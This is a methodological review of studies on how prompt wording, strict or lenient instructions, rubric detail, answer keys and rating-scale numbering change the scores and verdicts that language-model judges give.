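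All of those answers concern the same pair of business models, and the task was to choose between A and B, not to give a rating. A pair for which the language model strongly favored one option might have shown no effect. Even with an identical prompt, the language model's probability of choosing the first business model ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 runs.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) offers some support on a larger set of cases. Models read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers rewrote the policy in several ways, and three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and the burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six points unchanged.

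These equivalent rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts from four small judges, beyond the noise between repeated runs. They changed none beyond that noise for a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol. Changing the syntax had a larger effect than substituting synonyms for all five judges, though the gap was under three percentage points for four of them. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front without rewording them had the largest effect on three of the four small judges.

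GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing was rewritten, so correcting for noise considerably reduces the measured effect of rewording. A judge's stability under rewording can also depend on the base policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four small judges under one base policy and the least stable under another.

Subasic and colleagues found much larger effects. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when several sets of scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Five runs of the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average was 0.40 according to their table and 0.24 according to their text. Agreement varied widely by task. When Kimi K2.5 rated whether answers were grounded in a source, its kappa across wordings was 0.90, about the same as for repeated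 runs of one prompt. The average for open-ended answers rated on a 1–10 scale was 0.28, but this kappa counts a change from 8 to 7 as complete disagreement.

Some of this may reflect real changes in meaning. Three annotators rated how far the prompts in each pair required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but well short of the unanimity that Weng and colleagues required. But ten freelancers who worked from the same paraphrases reached a kappa of 0.80, so the differences in wording did not confuse people much. Ordinary randomness can lower agreement as much as rewording does. With the temperature raised to 0.7, repeats of an identical prompt agreed at only 0.39.

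Researchers disagree about what counts as the same prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests prompt sensitivity using only typos, added line breaks and synonyms. It treats a full paraphrase as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation. This rule is sensible for validating one fixed prompt, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether different wording would have changed a published score.

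Results are harder to interpret when supposedly equivalent prompts differ in more than wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such prompts led to different majority verdicts, each based on 20 runs, in 5 of 20 cases. One of the prompts also contained step-by-step instructions, which may have changed how the judges did the task.

People react to wording too, so some of a model judge's sensitivity might mirror theirs. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this idea against human label variation, the differences between people who label the same text. They gave five open-weight models four tasks, including rating how offensive or polite a text is, and collected 100 answers for each text and prompt. For two of the tasks, they also recruited ten people for each text and prompt, using ten prompts per task.

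Both people and models shifted their answers when the prompt offered different labels or a different label format. Typos and a reversed order of labels affected models more than people. A shift after a change of labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is defective, weaker than a shift after a typo. The researchers chose some of the prompts for the human study because those prompts had moved the models most, which may exaggerate the contrast.

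### Instructions to be strict or lenient

Judges' verdicts shift strongly when rewording changes what the instruction asks for. Weng and colleagues also gave their judges a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. The lenient version replaced phrases such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changed verdicts across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

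In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the judges clearly responded more strongly to a new threshold than to new phrasing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, equivalent rewrites changed 3.6% of verdicts beyond noise, while the lenient policy changed 32%, all in the expected direction. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes. Still, changing a few percent of verdicts is enough to alter a close comparison between two agents.

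For numeric ratings, the most informative test comes from Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*. Six judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 under a neutral, a strict and a lenient prompt. The strict essay prompt told the judge to assume that the essay had flaws and to give 3 or less for any criterion without specific evidence. The lenient one told it to give 3 or more unless there was an obvious flaw. The mean scores were:

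| Items | Human raters | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean essays | 3.49 | 3.35 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| News summaries | 4.29 | 3.94 | 3.67 | 4.23 |

Song and colleagues report that the lenient prompt had about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measure both effects from the human mean. Compared with the neutral prompt, the strict prompt lowered scores by 0.61 for essays and 0.26 for summaries, while the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23 and 0.29. The strict prompt therefore had the larger effect only on essays. The summary comparison is also flawed because its "neutral" prompt already described the judge as strict and consistent.

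The strict prompt barely changed the ranking of the items. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.499 for the essays, compared with 0.504 for the neutral prompt. The difference for summaries was also too small to be statistically significant. So the strict prompt made the judges more severe but not noticeably better or worse at telling good texts from bad ones. The lenient prompt brought scores closer to the human ones on average, but mainly because the human scores were high. Its rank correlations were slightly lower.

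The strict and lenient prompts contain scoring rules as well as a tone, and an exam-marking study shows that the rules can matter far more than the tone. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students and scored out of 35. They added a three-sentence opening to the prompt that described the marker as harsh, asked for the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

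With this opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points, about three times the typical gap between two human markers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. The commercial models changed less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2.

The researchers then varied the sentences separately. On three models, the sentence with the word "harsh" changed the average error by less than two points when used alone. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the other two sentences left Mistral Small with an average error of 25 points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. The ban contradicts the marking scheme, which awards partial credit, and some models seem to have followed both. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions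 with a score of zero had explanations that listed partial credit. A strictness instruction can therefore cause extreme endpoint bias if it includes a rule that gives all imperfect work the lowest score.

A strict prompt can make scores more or less accurate, depending on how generous they were under a neutral prompt. On a second exam, in machine learning, Habibullah and colleagues found that the same strict opening made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the models had marked this exam too generously, so the added severity often offset an existing error.

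In a smaller test, nearly all the scores were already at the top of the scale before the prompt changed. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-OSS 120B to rate the explanations that four models had given in a sentiment task, on nine criteria with five labelled levels each. Adding three lines that asked for a harsh but fair evaluator lowered the average over all criteria and models from 4.54 to 4.35. The effect was uneven, with one model's mean coherence score falling from 4.86 to 3.63 while relevance stayed at or very near 5.00 for all four.

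Overton also found that the harsh prompt spread the scores more widely, and regards this as an improvement. The published figures suggest that the spread grew simply because scores fell. For each of the four models, the drop in the mean is almost identical to the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The two are equal only if all the movement is downward, and when most scores are 5s and some of them fall, the spread grows automatically. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether the explanations that lost points were the weaker ones. The original prompt had already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the test shows the effect of insisting on harshness rather than of mentioning it for the first time.

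### Instructions to use the full range

There is much less evidence on the effect of telling a judge to use the whole scale. Song and colleagues included this instruction in their neutral prompts but did not test otherwise identical prompts without it. Their strict and lenient prompts leave it out, so the neutral and strict prompts differ in both strictness and this instruction. The results are mean scores, so they also don't show how often the judges gave a 1 or a 5.

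The instruction may not work as intended, because a judge usually sees one item at a time and has no record of the scores it has given to others, so it cannot adjust for having avoided 1s and 5s. The instruction can only raise the probability of an endpoint on each item separately. If it does so as much for a summary that deserves a 4 as for one that deserves a 5, the judge will give more endpoint scores but its ratings will be no better.

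A proper test would add that one sentence to an otherwise unchanged prompt and run each version several times. The items would need reliable reference scores, including plenty of clear 1s and 5s. If the instruction corrects central tendency, the judge should give more 1s to items that deserve a 1 and more 5s to items that deserve a 5, while its scores for items that deserve a 2, 3 or 4 should change little.

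## Experiments that compare brief prompts with detailed guidelines

A rating prompt can be one sentence or several pages of guidelines. A longer prompt usually adds several elements at once, and each could affect scores differently.

- A definition fixes what the judge should rate. If it counts rudeness as toxic, rude sentences should score higher than under a definition limited to hate speech.
- A description of each score sets the boundaries between scores. If a 5 requires a text with no errors of any kind, few texts will qualify.
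- Scored examples show how severe other raters were, without stating a rule. They may also draw the judge toward the particular scores in the examples.
- A reasoning procedure changes what the judge works through before it gives a score. A checklist of possible faults will probably lower scores, because it directs the judge to look for faults.
- An answer key supplies facts that the judge may not know. It should raise scores for correct answers and lower them for wrong ones, so the scores spread out even if the mean hardly moves.

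### Ten models at three levels of detail

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models from seven companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate 501 short texts for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people also rated each sentiment text from 1 to 7, and fifteen rated each toxicity text on the same scale. Combining each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) gave 120 versions of the judge for each task. The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 range.

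The base prompt contained little more than the scale. For sentiment, it began "Rate whether the given sentence is positive or negative on a scale", gave the meanings of 1, 4 and 7, and specified the answer format. The short prompt had fuller instructions and three scored examples. Its toxicity version described scores of 1 and 7 and included a stereotype about Southerners as an example of a 4. The long prompt described every score and added scoring principles, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and more examples.

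The researchers measured agreement with the human averages using Krippendorff's alpha. Its values of 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for Fleiss' kappa, but it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. They measured bias by taking the absolute value of each judge version's mean shift from the human scores, then averaging these values across versions.

| Task and measure | Base | Short | Long |
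| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment: agreement with people | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment: mean absolute bias | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment: mean error per text | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Toxicity: agreement with people | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
| Toxicity: mean absolute bias | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Toxicity: mean error per text | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity: mean absolute bias without the −3 to 3 scale | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

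More detailed prompts hardly changed the sentiment ratings. For toxicity, they raised agreement from 0.910 to 0.941 and cut the bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points, but much of this gain came from a single scale. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges rated the texts too toxic, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint, and longer prompts reduced this error. Without that scale, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11, and the long prompt did no better than the short one.

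Part of the gain from the longer prompts may come from showing the judge how these particular raters used the scale, rather than from the added length. The human raters had worked from a description of every score, such as "clear offensive or derogatory implication" for a 4. The long prompt also described every score, and its examples came from texts that people had already rated.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute the difference between the two tasks to subjectivity. People agreed less about toxicity (an alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), which leaves more ambiguity that guidelines could reduce. But the sentiment ratings had little room for improvement, since judges already reached 0.96 with the base prompt. Two tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

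Changing only the amount of detail in the prompt moved a judge's mean toxicity rating by 0.15 points on average, but by 0.71 points in the most extreme case. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts by default. Their sentiment results support this advice better than their toxicity results do.

Bias and average error do not measure how often the judges gave a 1 or a 7, which the examples may have affected. No text had a human average of exactly 7, so the researchers used texts with an average of at least 6.7 as their examples of a 7.

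### A yes-or-no task with a stricter standard

In a separate task, the same ten models judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The judges received the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right.

Longer prompts made the judges stricter. With the base prompt, 81.3% of their errors were lenient, meaning they accepted a wrong answer. This share fell to 73.3% with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one.

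The judges chose between two verdicts rather than rating on an ordinal scale, so this result shows only that they moved the threshold for one decision. It cannot show central tendency, because there is no middle score, or a change in how judges use the ends of a rating scale.

The long prompt for this task had 14 worked examples and included rules such as these:

- "Multi-part questions: all required parts must be correct."
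- One critical error "makes the whole response FALSE", even if the final answer looks plausible.
- If the final answer matches the correct one, "verify that the reasoning path leading to it is logically sound".

Rules like these explain the standard and also make it stricter. An answer with the right result and a faulty derivation would pass if the judge compared only the results, but it should fail under the long prompt. The long prompt therefore resembles the strict safety policy that Weng and colleagues gave their judges, and its effect does not come only from the added detail.

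The lenient share also hides which errors changed. Each level of detail produced 12,000 verdicts, from 600 questions, ten models and two settings for reasoning effort. The published percentages and error totals imply these counts:

| Errors | Base | Short | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 330 | 283 | 249 |
| Correct answers rejected | 76 | 103 | 226 |
| Total | 406 | 386 | 475 |

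With the long prompt, judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many correct ones. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes. For 553 of the 600 questions, the researchers had no independent verdict on Gemini's answer, so they used the judges' majority verdict, which at least 90% of the judge versions shared. A judge that rejected an answer because of a real flaw in its reasoning was therefore marked wrong if nearly all the others had accepted it. At least one version dissented on 124 of these questions, and 125 of the long prompt's 150 additional rejections were on those 124. The results are good evidence that the long prompt made judges stricter, but weak evidence that it made them less accurate.

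### Supplying the correct answer

All the judges in that task were given the correct answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how ratings change without it. They had four small open-weight judges rate one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from three question-answering benchmarks, using a 1-to-5 scale. Each judge rated both answers once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without.

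| Measure | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the means | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The answer key moved scores toward both ends of the scale. For correct answers to average 4.90, at least about nine in ten must get a 5. So a judge that gives 3s and 4s to correct answers may be unable to identify them as correct. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake this for a tendency to avoid the endpoints.

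The size of the effect is less certain, because judges given the answer key also used a different rubric. They rated how consistent an answer was with the reference instead of how truthful it was. The correct answer also appears to be the same text as the reference, in which case a judge could give it a 5 just by matching the two. Matching would not explain why ratings for wrong answers fell by 0.72 points, so that drop is better evidence that the key helped. Larger models that already know the answers would presumably gain less.

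*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) more cleanly separates the effects of individual grading documents. Three LLM judges graded Thai bar exam essays with a grading regulation and a model answer, then with only one of them. Their agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 with both documents, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. The mean score GPT-5.4 Pro gave rose by 0.87 points without the regulation, so the regulation had made this judge stricter. Human examiners with both documents reached an alpha of only 0.36.

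Judges can agree closely and still score inaccurately. Judges given the same model answer will agree more, even if it leads them all to the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people.

### Decision rules for predicting a fan's rating

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used about 10,000 surveys that baseball fans filled in after a game. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment. The models predicted the rating from the comment alone.

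The researchers compared a baseline prompt with a customised one that added three decision steps and a request for a rationale. The steps were to treat any explicit overall verdict as primary, to weigh positives against negatives if there was none, and not to "over-penalize a minor complaint" in a strongly positive comment.

| Prompt | Model | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement | Mean absolute error | Mean shift |
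| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |

Hong and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 with both prompts, so only its results show the effect of the prompt. They conclude that a prompt tuned for one model does not transfer reliably to another, but they cannot establish this without baseline results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1-mini, because the customised prompt may have improved both models.

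The gain on GPT-4.1 is small and looks like the result of a general upward shift in scores. The average error rose for every fan rating from 0 to 3 and fell for every rating from 4 to 10. Exact agreement rose from 62% to 68% for fans who had given a 10 and fell from 13% to 12% for fans who had given a 0. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4.1 had scored almost a point too low on average, and about half the fans had given a 9 or 10, so almost any instruction that raised scores would have improved the overall figures. The warning about minor complaints pushes scores up because it guards only against scores that are too low.

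Hong and colleagues say the customised prompt corrects a bias against negative language. That fits the data, but the results provide little evidence that GPT-4.1 became better at telling satisfied fans from dissatisfied ones.

The request for a rationale probably contributed little. The model wrote the rationale after the score, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it could not influence the score. Even on GPT-4.1, the decision steps were not the only difference, because the customised prompt also left out the baseline's instructions to use only evidence in the fan's text and to give no score when there was too little evidence.

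The fan's comment mattered far more than the prompt. With the customised prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of comments with only positive sentiment keywords, but for 44% of those with only negative ones. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant experience with a vendor, and gave the game an 8, but GPT-4.1 predicted a 4. The fan didn't say how much the vendor mattered, and no guideline can add that information.

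### Rubrics and expert definitions in 2024

Two groups tested guidelines in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used eight collections of human-rated texts, with 34 criteria ranging from fluency to empathy. Their generic prompt asked for the quality of a response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next version added the name of one criterion, such as "Logicality". The full version also defined the criterion and described every score, with "The story is full of absurd things" for a 1. The average correlations with human ratings were:

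| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped five of the six judges. The full rubric then added almost nothing for the two OpenAI models, helped Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and made Phi-3 Medium worse.

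The benefit also depended on what the judges were rating. For short stories rated on unusual criteria, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with the criterion name to 0.340 with the full rubric. For news summaries rated on familiar criteria such as fluency, it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. Rubrics also have limits when the judge cannot do the task. When rating logical correctness, every judge except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to solutions with faulty logic. Correlations alone do not show whether rubrics made the judges more severe or lenient.

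*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024) compared guidelines for experts with simplified ones for novices. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rated about 300 arguments as low, medium or high on 15 aspects of quality. Under the expert guidelines, a premise is acceptable if it is "worthy of being believed". The novice standard is arguably easier to meet, because the reasons need only be believable in the sense that "they could be true".

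GPT-3.5 leaned heavily toward medium ratings with the expert guidelines and gave high ratings more often with the novice guidelines. Human experts using the expert definitions spread their ratings almost evenly over low, medium and high, so GPT-3.5's medium ratings suggest a bias toward the middle of the scale. PaLM 2 stayed closer to the human distribution, so expert guidelines do not push every model toward the middle.

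The expert and novice prompts differed in more than their definitions. The expert prompt presented an issue and a stance on it, while the novice prompt merged them into a conclusion and called the argument "reasons". Any of these differences could have caused the change in GPT-3.5's ratings.

### Why the results conflict

Detailed guidelines seem to help most when a brief prompt leaves unclear what quality the judge should rate. A judge needs more guidance on what counts as moderately toxic, or as a logical story, than on what counts as a positive sentence. This would explain why guidelines helped with toxicity and unusual story criteria but did little for sentiment and fluency. The evidence is indirect, because these tasks also differ in difficulty and in how well judges did without guidelines.

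Ratings can also be wrong for reasons other than an unclear construct. The judges that rated factual answers without a key lacked knowledge that the key would have supplied. The models that predicted fans' ratings lacked information that was in neither the comment nor the prompt. Longer guidelines should do little for a judge that lacks such knowledge or information, apart from making it more severe or more lenient overall.

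Long prompts can also contain some elements that help and others that hurt. *Agreement Without Alignment* summarises a 2026 study of essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt. A prompt with both representative examples and a complex rubric could therefore do better or worse than a brief one, depending on which effect was larger.

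Most of the experiments cannot separate such effects, because they changed several ingredients together:

| Study | What changed | Ingredient isolated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Instructions, score descriptions, principles, reasoning procedure, examples | None |
| Guerra and colleagues | Answer key, rating criterion | None, though the key is the main change |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | Grading regulation or model answer, one at a time | Each of the two |
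| Hong and colleagues | Decision steps, rationale, rules on evidence and missing scores | None |
| Murugadoss and colleagues, generic prompt to criterion name | Name of the criterion | The name, apart from minor wording |
| Murugadoss and colleagues, criterion name to full rubric | Definition, score descriptions | None |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Definitions, presentation of the argument | None |

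None of these experiments varies only the descriptions of individual scores, even though they are the part of the prompt most directly related to how often a judge gives a 1 or a 5.

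## Experiments that change the numbers on the scale

Some studies rate toxicity from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 5. Readers often convert both to a common range and treat the ratings as the same measurement. This is valid only if a judge puts each text at the same relative position on both scales.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues tested this on 1,700 sentences from US news articles (for political leaning), 5,000 film reviews (for sentiment) and 5,000 online comments (for toxicity). They built 16 scales by combining three features:

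- Format: continuous, with decimals allowed, or ordinal, with whole numbers only.
- Range: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- Sign: signed scales centred on 0 (−1 to 1, −2 to 2, −5 to 5, −10 to 10) or unsigned ones (1 to 3, 1 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 20).

Five models scored every text on all 16 scales, with and without a rubric in the prompt. The researchers then compared the 40 pairs of scales that differ in only one feature: 8 pairs differ in format, 24 in range and 8 in sign.

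With zᵢₛ as the score of text i on scale s, normalised to run from 0 to 1, the two measures for a pair of scales s and t and N texts are:

- Numerical sensitivity: Σ|zᵢₛ − zᵢₜ| / N, the average distance that a score moves.
- Semantic sensitivity: the share of texts that change category, where the categories are the low, middle and high thirds of the range.

| Feature changed | Average shift | Texts that change category |
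| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of 0.10 is one point on a 0–10 scale. The averages combine tasks with very different results. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of the toxicity texts changed category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. The task accounted for 59% of the variation in category changes and the choice of model for only 1%, so a stable result on sentiment does not show that toxicity ratings will be stable.

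Adding the rubric barely changed sensitivity, by at most 0.007 for any feature. Vague criteria are therefore an unlikely cause of the sensitivity, and the step of turning a judgement into a number is a more likely one. But the rubric described only low, middle and high evidence for each dimension, so describing every score might still help. Moving the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting reduced the average shift slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016.

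Part of the range effect comes from the scales' labels. The 3-point political scale is labelled "left", "neutral" and "right", while the first two labels on the 5-point scale are "far left" and "left". A plainly left-wing sentence should therefore get a 1 on the first scale and a 2 on the second, which normalise to 0 and 0.25, so a judge that followed both prompts perfectly would still appear sensitive to range. The toxicity scales avoid this problem because "extremely toxic" marks the top of both.

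### What rounding alone would do

Some of the format effect is unavoidable. A text with a normalised score of 0.62 on a continuous scale has to be scored 0.5 on a 3-point ordinal scale, because the only choices are 0, 0.5 and 1. The score shifts by 0.12 even though the assessment of the text is the same.

When scores run from 0 to 1, one step on a k-point scale is h = 1/(k − 1). Rounding to the nearest point moves a score by up to h/2, and by h/4 on average if the scores are evenly spread. Rounding can also change a score's category. On the 3-point scale, scores between 0.25 and 0.33 move from low to middle, and scores between 0.67 and 0.75 move from high to middle. Together, these ranges contain one sixth of all scores if the scores are evenly spread.

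| | 3-point scale | 21-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift from rounding | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Largest possible shift from rounding | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Observed shift when the format changes | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| Category changes from rounding | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Observed category changes | 18–20% | 18–20% |

Rounding could explain most of the effect on the 3-point scale, but not on the 21-point scale. There, rounding would contribute only 0.025 of the observed 0.078 even if it moved every score by the largest possible amount. At least 0.053 must come from something else, such as the extra labels on the ordinal scale, random variation between runs, or a real difference in how models use whole numbers and decimals.

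Real scores are not evenly spread. Jo and colleagues found that models often chose whole numbers and the midpoint even when decimals were allowed. Whole numbers need no rounding, so rounding probably contributes less than the averages in the table.

Changing the range also moved scores more between ordinal scales (0.128) than between continuous scales (0.068), where a judge doesn't need to round. Changing the sign leaves the spacing between scores the same, so rounding cannot explain any shift this causes.

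### Without a repeat baseline

Jo and colleagues do not describe running any scale twice, so nobody knows how much of these shifts would occur if the same scale were used twice. The amount could be large. One step on a 5-point scale is 0.25, so a judge that moved 20% of its scores by one step on a second run would show a shift of 0.05, half the reported average. The published confidence intervals are very narrow, but they come from resampling the texts and do not cover variation between runs.

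The 0.10 and 20% figures therefore overstate the scale's effect by an unknown amount. The rubric result is also less certain than it looks, because if much of the 0.10 is noise, a rubric could have reduced the scale's effect without changing the total much. A second run of all 16 scales would settle both points.

However, random variation would move scores up about as often as down, so it cannot explain the large shift in toxicity ratings toward one end of the scale.

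### Reading zero as "not toxic"

Between 12% and 22% of the comments fell into the high-toxicity category on continuous unsigned scales, compared with 47% to 52% on continuous signed scales. Jo and colleagues suggest that models took 0, rather than the lowest number, to mean "not toxic".

Suppose a comment deserves a 4 on the 0–10 scale, which normalises to 0.4, in the middle category. A model that treats the −5 to 5 scale as if it began at 0 uses only the upper half, so it gives the comment a 2. That normalises to 0.7, in the high category. In general, a severity of t between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + t/2, so harmless comments move from the bottom of the scale to the middle, and everything above a third of full severity counts as highly toxic.

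The models made this mistake despite being told to give non-toxic texts the lowest score. People read signed numbers in a similar way. In the German survey on success in life, −5 seems to have suggested failure, and 0 only a lack of success. Some farmers in Montana took 0 to mean "no effect". On a toxicity scale, −5 has no obvious meaning, though it could stand for unusual kindness. Political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites, so a 0 in the middle fits them.

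Toxicity was the only construct in the study that runs from absence to presence, so another feature of the task could be responsible. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff, using different texts and mostly different models, also found that toxicity scores were too high on a signed scale. In their most extreme case, changing only the scale moved a judge's mean by 0.93 points on the 1–7 range.

The survey experiments suggested that renumbering would matter most when a prompt labels few of the scores. The results of Jo and colleagues fit this. Changing the sign recategorised 24.4% of texts on continuous scales, where the prompt describes only the low end, the middle and the high end, and 16.3% on ordinal scales, most of which have more labels. The two kinds of scale also differ in format, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

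A researcher who compared only category shares could easily choose the wrong scale. In the human labels, 43% of the comments fall in the high category, which is closer to the share from the signed scales than from the unsigned ones. But those labels record the proportion of annotators who called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

### Which range agrees best with people

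Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the same 150 items on each of three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, which cover sentence similarity, toxicity, moral decisions, summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers. For each item, the researchers compared the people's average score with the models' average score.

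| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between people and models (intraclass correlation) | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Mean difference, as a fraction of the scale | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Reliability of the human panel | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the model panel | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. The 0–5 scale also had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905) and the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers (0.570 against 0.517), though each of these results is based on 25 items.

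The ranking of the scales is less certain than the table suggests. Li and colleagues also ran two of the models at four temperatures. Llama's agreement with people on the 0–10 scale ranged from 0.694 to 0.753, and Gemini's on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. Both ranges are wider than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales. An average over six models should vary less than a single model's result, so the ranking may still be right, but the 0.013 difference between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales is too small to justify recommending one over the other.

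Differences among the human raters may also partly explain the weak result for 0–10. Reliability among the six women was nearly the same on 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932), but among the six men it fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The human ratings on the 0–10 scale were therefore noisier, which would lower their agreement with any judge.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead found a slight advantage for finer scales. Measured on the 1–7 range, their judges' average error was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the two 7-point scales. Three differences between the two studies could explain this disagreement.

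The most important factor is probably whether judges could answer in fractions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had to use whole numbers on the 7-point scales, but the human reference was an average over ten or fifteen people, so it was usually a fraction. Even a perfect judge would miss such a reference by about a quarter of a point on average. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, rounding to whole numbers would raise an average error of 0.44 to about 0.50. The observed error on the 1–7 scale was 0.51, so rounding could account for nearly the whole difference from the finer scales. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their 0–5 scale avoided this rounding error.

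The studies also differed in the human ratings they used for comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared all their judges with one set of human ratings on a 1–7 scale. Li and colleagues had people rate on the same scales as the models, so their result shows which scale people and models use most similarly.

The tasks also differed, and the best scale can depend on the task and on the measure of agreement. For sentiment, Jo and colleagues measured rank correlation with human scores. The 3-point ordinal scales did worst, at 0.87 to 0.90, while other scales reached up to 0.95. A 3-point scale produces many ties, so its ranking cannot fully match that of finely graded human scores. For political leaning, they sorted the scores into left, centre and right and compared these with the news outlet's leaning. The 3-point ordinal scale did best on this task, with an F1 score (a measure of classification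 accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the 21-point scale.

Which scale better matches human ratings can depend on how agreement is measured, even for the same texts. In *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) had GPT-4o rate the quality of text extracted from web pages and compared its ratings with their own. The model either chose one of five classes directly or gave a score from 1 to 100, which the researchers mapped to the five classes. For texts in their original language, the ordinary correlation was higher when the model chose a class directly (0.84 against 0.80), but the rank correlation was higher with the 100-point scale (0.71 against 0.68).

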